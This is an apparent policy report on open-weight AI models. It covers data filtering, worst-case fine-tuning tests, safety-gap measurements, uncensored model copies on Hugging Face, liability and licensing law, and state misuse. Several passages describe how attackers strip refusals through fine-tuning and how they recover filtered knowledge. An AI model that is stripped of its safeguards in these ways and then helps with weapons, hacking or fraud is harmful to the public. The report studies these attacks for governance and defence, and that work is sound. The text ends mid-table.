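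The factor of 7,000 describes how little medicine the model learned during training, and closing that gap afterwards takes far less work. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also removed medical documents from the training data of a model with about a billion weights. After fine-tuning on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, about as much text as a novel, the model predicted such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

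That seems to contradict the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* because the studies measured different things. A model can probably learn the style and vocabulary of medical papers long before it can answer hard questions about them. A claim about tamper resistance therefore means little unless the developer says what the attacker was trying to recover.

Glarou and Jaggi also strengthened filtering by adding one step every 50 steps of ordinary training that pushed the model to predict medical text worse. Recovery then took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as after filtering alone. In their smallest model, the added steps only tripled the number of tokens, so the method may work better in larger models. It also made performance in biology somewhat worse.

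Filtering also seems to work better in larger models. Rathi and Radford found that its effect on medical knowledge grew from their smallest model, with 61 million weights, to their largest. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models of up to three billion weights that work with proteins instead of language. With viral proteins removed from the training data, larger models generally lost more of their ability with viruses, but none of their ability with other proteins.

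The model in *Deep Ignorance* is larger than all of these 2026 models, but Llama 3.1 405B is nearly sixty times its size. A developer who relies on filtering for a leading model is therefore extrapolating from results on much smaller models.

### Where filtering falls short

A user can give a filtered model the missing knowledge by including it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and their filtered models answered well when the relevant summary came with the question. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but every combination of defences failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. An attacker could supply such text by connecting the model to a search engine or a folder of papers.

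The researchers reply that someone who can find the right paper with a search engine doesn't gain much from a model that reads it. This is partly true, but many novices in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial chose the wrong DNA fragments even though they had full access to the internet. A model with a general understanding of biology could help such people choose among the papers they find and apply them correctly.

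Filtering training data also works only for some kinds of harm. It can keep a model from learning the particular facts needed to explain how to grow a virus, but writing abuse requires hardly any facts. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that removing a whole scientific field from the data protects a model more durably than removing toxic language or a very narrow topic.

Hacking may be the hardest case because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming. A model that can understand a complicated program, trace what it does with strange inputs and repair it already has much of the skill needed to attack it. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive from defensive skill as an unsolved problem.

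Training hacking skill back into a model takes fewer documents than restoring biology knowledge, because the model can learn hacking by trial and error. GLM-5.3 showed how much hacking skill later training can add. Moonshot removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, which may slow attackers down, but we can't rely on that until someone has seriously tried to train the skill back in.

Dangerous knowledge is also hard to separate from useful knowledge in biology. Thinking Machines suggests that much dangerous biology consists of specific experimental findings, which a developer can leave out of the training data, but warns that a strong model may be able to work out some of them. Removing too much biology also makes the model less useful to vaccine researchers. A developer may not discover that a filter failed until it has paid for the whole training run.

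OpenAI's gpt-oss shows that a milder measure can fail. The company filtered hazardous text about weapons out of the training data and roughly halved several collections of biology text. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared the larger gpt-oss model with OpenAI's o4-mini, which was about as capable in general but had not had its biology data halved. With refusals removed, the two did about equally well on biology tests. This is little evidence about the effect of removing a subject completely, because a model can learn a fact from half as many documents. But it shows that a developer's statement that it "reduced" dangerous data is no evidence of safety without a test.

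Despite these gaps, Tse and colleagues rank careful selection of training data among the strongest defences for open-weight models. They advise developers to combine it with other defences.

### The worst-case test

Since any safeguard in the weights may fail, a developer should find out what the model can do after an attack. In a worst-case test, the developer removes the safeguards, trains the model to strengthen its dangerous abilities, and then measures them. OpenAI ran such a test before it released gpt-oss in August 2025.

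Wallace and colleagues imagined a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with dangerous requests until it almost never refused, which did not reduce its general ability. They then trained one version in biology and another in hacking.

For biology, the researchers let the model practise searching the web and trained it on exam questions, specialist datasets and laboratory instructions with deliberate errors to find. The released model had scored zero on a test of long answers about creating biological threats because it refused every question. The trained version scored higher than the researchers' estimate for human experts, about 20%, but it did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions.

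The model's hacking training used 264 puzzles from security competitions. Its score on harder puzzles rose by less than the margin of error. Without hints, it failed every simulated attack on a network, as did OpenAI's closed model o3. Most of its mistakes were general ones, such as managing time badly or giving up on a good approach too soon.

The researchers compared the retrained models with o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of danger, and, for biology, with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. In biology, gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the rest. On four outside tests from SecureBio, it matched o3 on average and beat DeepSeek's R1 by about three to five points. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities of open-weight models without substantially advancing them, which helped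 persuade the company to publish the weights.

The comparison was stricter on gpt-oss than it had to be, because the rival open-weight models did not get the same hostile training. With that training, they might have matched gpt-oss. But the absolute result may be too low, because the training sets were small, the tools were simple, and the team did not try putting the filtered documents back. Attackers can also retrain the same weights with methods that didn't exist in August 2025. A worst-case test measures what one team achieved at one time, which is only a minimum for what attackers can achieve.

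Thinking Machines ran a lighter test on its two Inkling models. It held that refusals "cannot be treated as a durable safeguard" for open weights, so it used fine-tuning to make versions that complied with harmful requests. It then ran its weapons and hacking tests on those versions.

| | gpt-oss (OpenAI, 2025) | Inkling (Thinking Machines, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Were the refusals removed? | Yes | Yes |
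| Were dangerous skills trained up? | Yes, in biology and hacking | The company describes no such training |
| Compared with | Open-weight models and o3 | Existing open-weight models |
| Conclusion | A small addition in biology, no important advance in hacking | No new help with weapons or hacking |

The Inkling test covers only part of the worst case, because it shows what a casual attacker would get by removing the refusals but not what a determined one could add. Thinking Machines also reports its conclusion without scores, so outsiders can't tell whether Inkling was far below the strongest open models or only just level with them. FAR.AI separately tested Inkling's abilities in weapons and hacking and found nothing that would meaningfully raise the risk beyond that of existing open models.

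The lighter test may be enough for a moderately capable model. If stronger open models are already available, an attacker who wants to train a model in dangerous skills would do better to start with one of those. A developer whose model is near the frontier can't use this argument and needs the full test.

### When removable safeguards matter

Easy removal is dangerous only if the stripped model can do much more harm than the guarded one. We can write the harm that a release adds beyond the baseline as:

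added harm = G + r × (S − G)

Here G is the added harm if everyone used the guarded model, S is the added harm if everyone used a stripped copy, and r is the share of would-be attackers who get a stripped copy.

Suppose society could accept 5 units of added harm. A weak model adds 1 unit with its safeguards intact (G = 1) and 3 with them removed (S = 3). Even if every attacker removes the safeguards, the added harm is 3, so the developer can safely publish the model with safeguards that a student could remove. A strong model also has G = 1, but S = 100. If one attacker in ten gets a copy without safeguards, the added harm is 10.9. To stay within the limit, the safeguards would have to stop about 96% of attackers from removing them, and no refusal training comes close to that.

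In this sum, refusal training lowers G but hardly affects S. Successful filtering lowers S, so it helps even if every attacker removes the refusals.

However, a small difference between the guarded and the stripped model doesn't make a release safe. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking tasks, so on those tasks the published model was already about as dangerous as a stripped one, and the difference was close to zero. The difference measures how much depends on the safeguards holding. To decide whether the release is acceptable, a developer also needs to know how S compares with the limit.

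Dombrowski and colleagues built their toolkit to measure this difference, which they call the safety gap. They multiply a model's accuracy on WMDP by the share of dangerous requests it complies with, which gives a rough score between 0 and 1 for how much dangerous help the model would provide. They tested Llama 3 models with one billion to 405 billion weights and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models with half a billion to 72 billion.

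Most of the Llama models with safeguards intact scored below 0.05 in biology, whatever their size. If the developer had tested only those, the largest would have looked about as harmless as the smallest. With the safeguards removed, larger models scored higher, and the gap between the two versions also grew with size. The Qwen models followed the same pattern.

The scores probably understate how quickly the danger grows. Accuracy in biology rose from about 55% in the smallest Llama model to about 85% in the largest, but guessing alone gives 25%. The share of questions the model could answer without guessing therefore doubled, from about 40% to about 80%. Exam accuracy is only an indirect measure of how much a model could help with a weapon, and neither family of models had safeguards designed to resist tampering. The trend still matters to developers, because a safeguard that was good enough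 for last year's model may be inadequate for a larger one with the same refusal rate.

### One stripped copy is enough

If one skilled person removes the safeguards from a published model and shares the result, everyone else can download it. So even if most criminals lack the skill to remove safeguards themselves, as developers sometimes argue, that is little reassurance. The relevant skill is that of the most capable person willing to share a modified copy. That person need not have a criminal purpose, since many people remove refusals because they find them annoying or object to them on principle.

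Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models to disable their safeguards. They also report that the larger gpt-oss model had more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face. If just one download in a million led someone to remove the model's safeguards and publish the result, the chance of at least one such copy appearing within a month would be about 95%. Many downloads are automatic or repeated, so the number of people is smaller, but a popular model would soon reach the same probability.

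For refusals, a developer should assume that r is close to 1 for anyone who can run the model. Takedowns by hosting sites and the cost of running a large model still keep out some casual users.

If a model's training data was filtered well, a copy with that safeguard undone should take longer to appear, because whoever makes it needs good data on the missing subject as well as skill in fine-tuning. But that person may be acting in good faith. For example, a vaccine laboratory could retrain a filtered model on virology papers and publish it to help other laboratories. Attackers could then download it without having to collect the papers themselves.

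## Finding out who will run the model and who can be held responsible

Once a model's safeguards are gone, the risk of getting caught is much of what still discourages misuse. The vaccine laboratory that retrains a filtered model and publishes the result has good reasons to be careful, because it has a known name and address and carries insurance. A stranger who downloads the laboratory's copy may have no known name or address and no insurance. A developer has to work out who is likely to run its model before it counts on the law to restrain them.

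### From developer to user

Five kinds of actor can handle an open-weight model. The developer trains it and publishes the weights. A hosting site such as Hugging Face stores them for download. A modifier fine-tunes, compresses or merges them and publishes a derivative. A deployer runs the original or the derivative, and a user enters requests and acts on the answers. These actors may all be separate parties in different countries, which, as Casper and colleagues point out, makes it harder to determine who is accountable for harm.

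The law restrains one of these parties only if someone can identify it, it has a legal duty that covers the harm, someone would notice a breach, and a court or regulator can make it pay or stop.

| Party | Can anyone identify it? | Does it have a legal duty? | Would anyone notice a breach? | Can anyone make it pay or stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Nearly always | Yes for the release itself; disputed for what others do with the model | Often, because outsiders can test the weights | It can pay up to what it owns, but it can't recall the weights |
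| Hosting site | Yes | Mainly to act on reports of illegal content | Yes, if somebody reports it | It can delete only its own copy |
| Modifier | A company, yes; a hobbyist, often only by an account name | Seldom, for an unpaid hobbyist | Rarely | A company can pay; a hobbyist may lose an account |
| Deployer | An organisation, yes; a private person, rarely | An organisation has many; a private person has few beyond criminal law | Sometimes | An organisation usually can pay |
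| User | At work, usually; at home, rarely | Criminal law, and at work the employer's rules | Sometimes | It depends on whether the police find the person |

A hospital that runs a model on its own servers to draft patient notes does well on nearly all of these tests. Suppose a draft leaves out an allergy, the doctor misses the mistake, and the patient has a severe reaction. The patient knows which hospital treated them. The hospital owes its patients reasonable care whatever software it uses, and it has insurance and a reputation to protect. But the mistake may go unnoticed, because the patient may put the reaction down to bad luck and the managers may not know that a model was involved. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects complaints from workshops that the US standards agency NIST held with about 200 outside experts, including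 that organisations don't know which systems their staff use, particularly on personal devices.

Now suppose an anonymous person uses a modified model that no longer refuses harmful requests to write messages that trick pensioners out of their savings. Fraud is a crime everywhere, so this person has a legal duty too. But the victims see only a false name, and because the model runs on the person's own computer, no provider has account records or logs to give the police, so the money may be gone before anyone finds the fraudster.

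Since all four tests have to hold, the chance that a party faces consequences is roughly the product of the chances at each step. With invented figures, the hospital is certain to be identifiable and to have a duty, there is a 40% chance that someone notices, and there is a 95% chance that it pays, which makes 38%. The fraudster also has a certain duty, but a 2% chance of being identified, a 50% chance that the victim notices, and a 50% chance that the courts can do anything make 0.5%. If the harm and the penalty are both €100,000, the hospital's expected bill is €38,000 and the fraudster's is €500. Doubling the penalty would add €38,000 to the hospital's expected bill and only €500 to the fraudster's, so tougher laws mostly affect people who were already fairly careful.

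When a model's weights are open, the police can't use a closed provider's records to catch fraudsters, but they can still follow bank transfers and phone records, as they did before AI. Someone planning a mass killing, though, may not care about penalties.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and supplies it in the EU under its own name, even for free. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the Act applies to both worldwide if they place AI on the EU market, so a developer can't avoid its duties by moving abroad. Amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, but they mainly concern deadlines and supervision, according to *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*,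 a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

The Act's definition of a deployer leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities, so someone who runs a model at home for private purposes has none of a deployer's duties. A fraudster can't count on this exception, but the Act would add little to the criminal laws that a fraudster is already breaking.

If the hospital buys a finished note-taking product, it is only a deployer, but it is also the provider if its own staff build the system from downloaded weights and put it to use under the hospital's name. The distinction probably makes little difference for drafting notes, because the heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, such as deciding which emergency patients to treat first. For these uses, a provider must manage risks, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. A deployer must keep the system's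 logs and assign competent people to supervise it. These duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Until then, the hospital is bound mostly by data-protection and medical law.

A modifier can also take on a provider's duties. This happens when someone puts their own name on a high-risk system, substantially changes one, or gives an ordinary system a new, high-risk purpose. Under a rule of thumb in the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider if the change takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Even then, their duties cover only the change.

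That rule depends on how much compute a modification takes, not on how dangerous the result is. FAR.AI's researchers removed a model's refusals with 51 training examples, or with no training at all, which takes far less than a third of the original compute. A company that uses a lot of compute to teach a model Finnish could cross the threshold, while someone who makes the same model help with weapons stays far below it. Even above the threshold, a hobbyist who publishes a copy without refusals for free may not count as a provider, because the Act covers only supply in the course of a commercial activity.

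Open releases get a partial exemption. Developers of general-purpose models can skip the technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model if they publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and if their licence lets anyone use, change and share the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it limits use to research or restricts companies with many users. Developers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a Swiss open model, describes publishing this summary and a document on transparency and copyright.

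The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Llama 3.1 405B passed that level in 2024, at about 3.8 × 10²⁵. Developers of such models must test for serious risks and reduce them, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents, whether the weights are open or closed. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code encourages developers of open-weight models to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warnings to the people who will build on the model, because developers can hardly monitor these models after release.

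Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to withdraw a model. That order would end access to a closed model, but if the weights had been published, it would only close the official download page, and people could keep using copies they had already downloaded.

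### Compensation in Europe

Regulators enforce the AI Act, but someone who has been harmed usually wants compensation, which liability law covers. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. Courts can order a manufacturer to hand over evidence. They can also presume the defect or the causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

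The directive does not cover free and open-source software that its maker develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes weights for research should normally be exempt. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a company that gives its weights away to attract customers to a paid service. The exemption does not cover commercial products built on free software. If a firm builds free weights into a note-taking system and sells it to hospitals, an injured patient can claim against that firm even if the fault was in the weights. A business that substantially modifies a product and then supplies it also counts as a manufacturer.

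The directive offers little to victims of deliberate misuse. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss, so a pensioner who has sent savings to a fraudster has no claim under it. It is also not obvious that a model is defective because a stranger removed its safeguards. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over careless use of AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

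### State laws and negligence in the United States

American victims rely mostly on state law. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish certain information when they release a new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The law makes no exception for open weights, but a developer that trains efficiently could publish a very capable model without reaching the compute threshold. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but victims cannot sue under the law for their own losses. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also imposes safety and reporting duties on large developers.

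A victim who wants damages will usually have to argue negligence, which means showing that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the harm. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let such claims proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of a teenage user, but Character.AI ran the service itself. With open weights, one person may modify the model and another may use it to commit a crime. Courts often treat a deliberate crime by someone else as breaking the causal link between the defendant's conduct and the harm, unless the defendant should have foreseen the crime.

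Whether a developer should have foreseen a crime may depend on its own tests. Z.ai measured how well GLM-5.3 built working attacks before publishing it, so it could hardly claim that it didn't foresee hacking. This gives developers a reason to avoid thorough worst-case tests, because the results are evidence against them. Courts could remove that reason by treating a failure to test a powerful model as careless in itself. GLM-5.3's MIT licence disclaims all liability, but the disclaimer can bind only people who accept the licence, not the victims of an attack.

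### How far licence terms reach

Developers can try to limit harmful uses through a licence. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) describes the RAIL family of licences, which combines open access with clauses against harmful uses. Other developers write their own licences. The Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* reports that these custom licences are increasingly popular and that many restrict use. Permissive licences, such as the MIT licence on GLM-5.3, allow almost anything.

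A use policy conflicts with a permissive licence, so adding one doesn't solve the problem. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that Apache 2.0, one of the most common permissive licences, doesn't allow later limits on use. The Apertus weights come under Apache 2.0, but people must agree to an acceptable-use policy before downloading them from Hugging Face. The download page records their agreement, which helps to identify the first recipient. But that person may pass the weights on under Apache 2.0 to someone who has never seen the policy.

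Copyright in weights is also doubtful, since a training program produces them rather than a human author. A copyright owner can sue anyone who copies the work without permission, but without copyright a licence is at most a contract, which binds only those who agreed to it.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how long use restrictions remain visible as people modify models. They collected the Hugging Face pages of 2.14 million models in October 2025 and reconstructed more than a million links between models and their derivatives. They identified 1,916 original models with restrictions on harmful use, traced 133,812 descendants of those models, and used a program to check each descendant's licence for similar restrictions.

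The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved every 1.31 steps. At that rate, about 59% would show one after a single step, 20% after three and 2% after seven. The team also checked how often an outsider could tell from public records which terms applied. This was possible for 38% of models one step from the original. The share rose above half at some points between the second and fourth steps, then fell to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. When an outsider couldn't tell, the main reason was that people who published derivatives had left out the licence. The Open Source Initiative likewise reports that about half of the models it examined had no licence.

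Xu and colleagues stress that a restriction may still be legally binding after it has vanished from a model's page. The loss of this public evidence makes no difference to the fraudster, but it matters a lot to the hospital, whose lawyers want to know what they may do with a derivative.

Hosting sites could improve these records. In the team's simulations, making derivatives inherit their parents' terms had no effect when enforcement was 50% or lower, partly because many chains start with a model that has no terms to inherit. Requiring every model to declare its terms, with a restrictive default, worked better. At 75% enforcement, the share of models whose terms outsiders could trace fell below a fifth after about twenty steps on average, rather than seven, though the simulations varied widely.

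More terms disappear when programmers build models into applications. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, found that programmers replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones in 35.5% of these cases. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found that licences written for AI, including those that prohibit uses such as surveillance, carried over in only 4.2% of cases. It advises developers who need compliance to rely on contracts or controlled access as well as licences.

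Commercial modifiers are easier to catch, because many people examine their products. In the mailing-list discussion of licences *Output derivatives clause*, Duan (2026) mentions that the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 without disclosing it. An anonymous modifier who is caught can start again under another name.

### Takedowns by hosting sites

A hosting site is easy to find and can delete a model within minutes. The EU's Digital Services Act protects sites from liability for what their users upload, as long as they don't know it is illegal and remove it promptly once they do. But a model that never refuses requests is not generally illegal in itself, so the site's own policy mostly determines whether it stays up.

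The largest count of such models comes from 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). The company identified 3,471 models on Hugging Face, published between January 2024 and early March 2026, whose makers had deliberately removed the refusals. It also found 8,164 compressed copies, which other people had mostly made so that the models would run on ordinary computers. One producer's 192 models had about 1,800 copies under other accounts. If Hugging Face deleted that producer's account, those copies would still be available.

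Three accounts had published 52% of the compressed copies. Closing them would remove about 4,200 copies from Hugging Face but leave almost 4,000 by other people, still more than one for every original, and anyone with the original can compress it again. One of the three accounts has disappeared from the site along with its models, though 10a Labs doesn't report who removed it. Copies also exist on other sites. Of the 1,643 applications that 10a Labs found using or recommending such models, 43% mentioned Ollama, a separate service for downloading and running models, and only 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face.

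Takedowns also hurt legitimate users. 10a Labs classified 25% of the applications as explicitly malicious and the other 75% as ambiguous, meaning they could serve legitimate or malicious purposes.

Some distributors of these models are businesses. Venice.ai commissioned a model that rarely refuses, and it sells access to several uncensored models at published prices. 10a Labs counted 73 repackaged copies of the commissioned model on Hugging Face. A regulator could easily find such a company or its bank account. The company may not have broken any existing legal duty, but legislators can create one much more easily than they can identify thousands of hobbyists.

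### Marks and monitoring after release

A developer can try to make misuse traceable by adding a watermark to what the model produces, which is a hidden pattern in text, sound or pictures that a detector can recognise. The AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark artificial content in a machine-readable way, and the deadline for systems already on the market passed on 2 December 2026. A closed provider can add the mark on its own computers. But Tse and colleagues explain that people can run an open-weight model without the marking software, and that fine-tuning can remove a mark trained into the weights.

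Rao and colleagues cite research showing that hostile users can easily remove watermarks from text. Even a perfect watermark would usually identify the model rather than the person who ran it. Watermarks are useful to a newspaper or hospital that wants to disclose which material came from AI. But an investigator who finds no watermark learns almost nothing, because the people with the most to hide have the strongest reason to remove it.

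Monitoring has a similar limit. Developers don't know how people use a model unless deployers watch its use and share what they find, according to research that Rao and colleagues reviewed. Even a conscientious hospital may be unable to share much, because its logs contain patients' data and the law can forbid disclosure without consent. It could still report that an error occurred, but practitioners told Rao and colleagues they were unsure where to report a model's behaviour. Existing AI incident databases use different criteria and rely heavily on news coverage.

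A common reporting system would mostly help with accidents. If ten hospitals using the same derivative model reported the same kind of dosing error, its maker could publish a correction and the hospitals could install it. Fraudsters can't be expected to report their own misuse, so that information has to come from victims, banks and police, and it will often not show which model was used.

### Should developers pay for what others do?

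People disagree about who should be held responsible for a harmful modification, and Tse and colleagues treat the question as unsettled. The main argument for making the developer pay is that only the developer can prevent all the misuse at once, by testing the model thoroughly, releasing it in stages or withholding the weights. The developer is also easy to find, while the person who did the harm may be anonymous or unable to pay. If developers never pay, victims bear the cost of a release that benefited the developer.

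The main argument against holding the developer liable is that it cannot control what strangers do with the model and receives only a small part of the benefit of a free release. Suppose publishing a model is worth 5 units to its developer and 100 to everyone else, and causes 20 units of expected harm. Society gains 85 units, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose 15, so it would keep the weights closed. Without any liability, however, the developer would also publish a model that caused the same harm but brought others only 10 units of benefit, and society would lose 5.

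Full liability could also drive out universities and non-profits, which have the least money to pay claims or buy insurance. It might not deter a foreign company with no assets in the victim's country, which could ignore a judgment against it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that merely closing access to open-weight models pushes the security problem into places that are harder to see and govern. It proposes instead that commercial distributors bear proportionate responsibility for harms they could have foreseen.

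A rule based on carelessness fits the evidence better than either extreme. A court would ask what the developer knew on the day of release, whether it had run a worst-case test, what the model added to what people could already do, and whether a staged release would have prevented the harm. A developer would have to pay for later crimes if it had published a dangerous model untested, but taking reasonable precautions would protect it from having to pay for every one. Judges would need to assess technical evidence on which experts disagree, and developers couldn't be sure what counted as reasonable until courts had decided enough cases.

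No liability rule works well for the largest harms, because the company responsible can't pay for them. Suppose a company worth $1 billion publishes a model that has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can lose at most $1 billion, so its expected loss is only $10 million and it has one-hundredth of the incentive it should have to prevent the damage. Compulsory insurance could narrow that gap if any insurer were willing to cover such a loss. Otherwise, the incentive has to come from duties that apply before the weights are published, such as the AI Act's testing requirements for models with systemic risk.

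## Judging the rule of law where the model will be used

The rule of law means that known laws bind everyone, including the state, and that independent courts enforce them. Without it, private people may misuse a model with published weights and go unpunished, because fines, lawsuits and prison sentences discourage misuse only where courts and police work. The state may also misuse the model itself, and these penalties won't deter a government that its own courts can't restrain.

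### Weak courts and unrestrained states

Criminals can choose where to work. Fraud gangs have run large scam centres in Myanmar's border regions for years, often protected by local militias, while many of their victims live in China, Europe and North America. A provider that keeps its model's weights private can shut such a gang's account from another continent, whatever the local police do. If the gang runs downloaded weights on its own machines, someone has to go there and stop it. An assessor who considers only the courts where the victims live will therefore overestimate the chance of punishment.

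Weak courts also affect honest deployers. A hospital has less reason to check a model's drafts carefully in a country where an injured patient would wait ten years for a judgment.

Effective police reduce the risk from criminals but increase the risk from a state that no court restrains. In China, getting online involves several layers of identity checks and surveillance, as Webster (2026) describes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* A fraudster there runs a real risk of arrest, but so does someone who organises against the Communist Party. In a country whose government has collapsed, a gang runs little risk of arrest, but the state may lack the staff and computers to watch anyone.

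Language models are useful to a surveillance agency because reading takes so much labour. An agency that intercepts a million messages a day would need 1,000 analysts to read them all if each analyst can read 1,000. If a model uses 300 tokens per message, it would process 300 million tokens a day, which would cost $90 at 30 cents per million. The model will make mistakes, but they may not deter an agency that never has to justify an arrest to a judge.

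But sorting messages doesn't require a leading model. Open-weight models good enough for much of this work have been public for years, so a new release may add little. It adds more if the new model can do something earlier ones couldn't, such as read a minority's language well or break into phones.

### When a provider can refuse

A company that keeps its model's weights private can refuse a government's demands. In early 2026 the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, pressed Anthropic to remove its safeguards against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, although it had a contract with the department worth up to $200 million. PC Gamer reports that more than 300 Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting the refusal. If Anthropic had published the weights, the department could have run its own copy.

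Refusing has less effect if the customer can go elsewhere. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within days, though it said the contract kept similar limits. The provider also has to know what the customer is doing, which is hard when the customer is an intelligence agency working on classified networks.

The provider must also be free to refuse a government's demands. An American company can defy the Pentagon and argue its case in court, but a Chinese company would find it much harder to defy the Ministry of State Security. Keeping a model closed therefore offers little protection against the provider's own government unless courts restrain that government. It can still protect people in other countries if the provider is willing to refuse their governments.

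### Documented use by security agencies

In the best-known case, Reuters reported in November 2024 on a paper in which six Chinese researchers described fine-tuning a version of Meta's Llama with 13 billion weights on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Some of the researchers were from institutes under the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science. The model, ChatBIT, was meant to process intelligence and help with operational decisions. Reuters could not confirm the model's capabilities.

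Llama gave these researchers a free starting point, but Alibaba and other Chinese companies had already published models of similar size that they could have used instead. Meta replied that one outdated American model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI. A few days later, it changed its policy to allow American defence agencies to use Llama. Meta's ban on military use had not stopped the Chinese researchers, so in practice it had mostly restricted governments that complied with it.

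In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to debug and promote a surveillance tool. The tool was designed to search Western social media for posts about protests in China, and its makers said they sent reports to the Chinese authorities. It appeared to run on one of Meta's Llama models. OpenAI could stop helping with the code, but Meta couldn't remove Llama from the tool. We don't know how well the tool worked. A different model could probably have done the same job, so Llama may have mainly made the tool easier to build.

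By late 2025 the Chinese military had largely turned to Chinese models. Reuters reviewed research papers, patents and procurement records and found a dozen army tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had presented a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek's technology. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task that would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify such claims. Publishing the weights probably made little difference here, since the Chinese army could have obtained a Chinese company's model anyway.

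In February 2026, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had refused to plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, for a user linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead with other tools and described operators running AI models on their own machines. Those models gave the operators a way around the refusal, though the campaign had hundreds of staff and could have gone ahead without any AI.

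These cases show that security agencies and military researchers use open-weight models, but not that releasing the weights greatly increased what China could do. All of the cases concern China, whose researchers publish papers and whose operators sometimes used an American service that was monitoring them. An agency that ran a downloaded model competently and secretly would leave almost no evidence, so we can infer little from the lack of documented cases elsewhere.

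### Amodei's argument about authoritarian development

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a July 2026 company statement that he worries most that an authoritarian government will build models more powerful than America's and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to impose extremely deep repression. For this danger, he considers it "irrelevant whether these models are released with open weights". The most dangerous model might be one that a company trains in secret and gives only to the army and the secret police.

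Amodei treats misuse of published models by hackers and terrorists as a secondary concern, though he agrees that open weights may increase that risk. To slow AI development in authoritarian countries, he would stop selling powerful chips to China and crack down on industrial-scale distillation, the training of a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities cheaply.

The DeepSeek tenders fit his argument. A government whose own companies make strong models can use them whether or not anyone else can download them. Forcing those companies to keep their weights closed would inconvenience foreign firms and universities without taking anything away from the government.

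But the argument covers only models that an authoritarian state can get at home. If an American company published a model well ahead of any Chinese model, the Chinese army would gain something it could not yet build. Amodei himself says that distillation already brings Chinese developers to within a few months of American ones, so such a release would give the army that ability roughly a few months sooner. An article in Just Security also argues against relying on secrecy, because Chinese firms can learn from closed models by processing their outputs. It mentions that some versions of Alibaba's Qwen told users they were Claude.

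People also disagree about whether export controls on chips work. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that three years of controls failed to open a lasting gap between American and Chinese AI, and instead pushed China to develop cheap models and give them away. They add that when the US allowed limited sales of the H200, which is better than the domestic chips available to Chinese labs, the Chinese government discouraged the labs from buying it. Amodei would reply that smuggling and distillation helped close the gap. We can't settle this from the size of the gap alone, because nobody knows how large it would have been without the controls.

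### States that can run a model but not build one

Running a leading model costs far less than training one. Webster notes that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars of hardware to work at full capacity, but many interior ministries could afford that. Most governments will never have the resources to build frontier models from scratch, according to another article in Just Security.

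| What the state can do | What it could use without the release | What publication adds |
|---|---|---|
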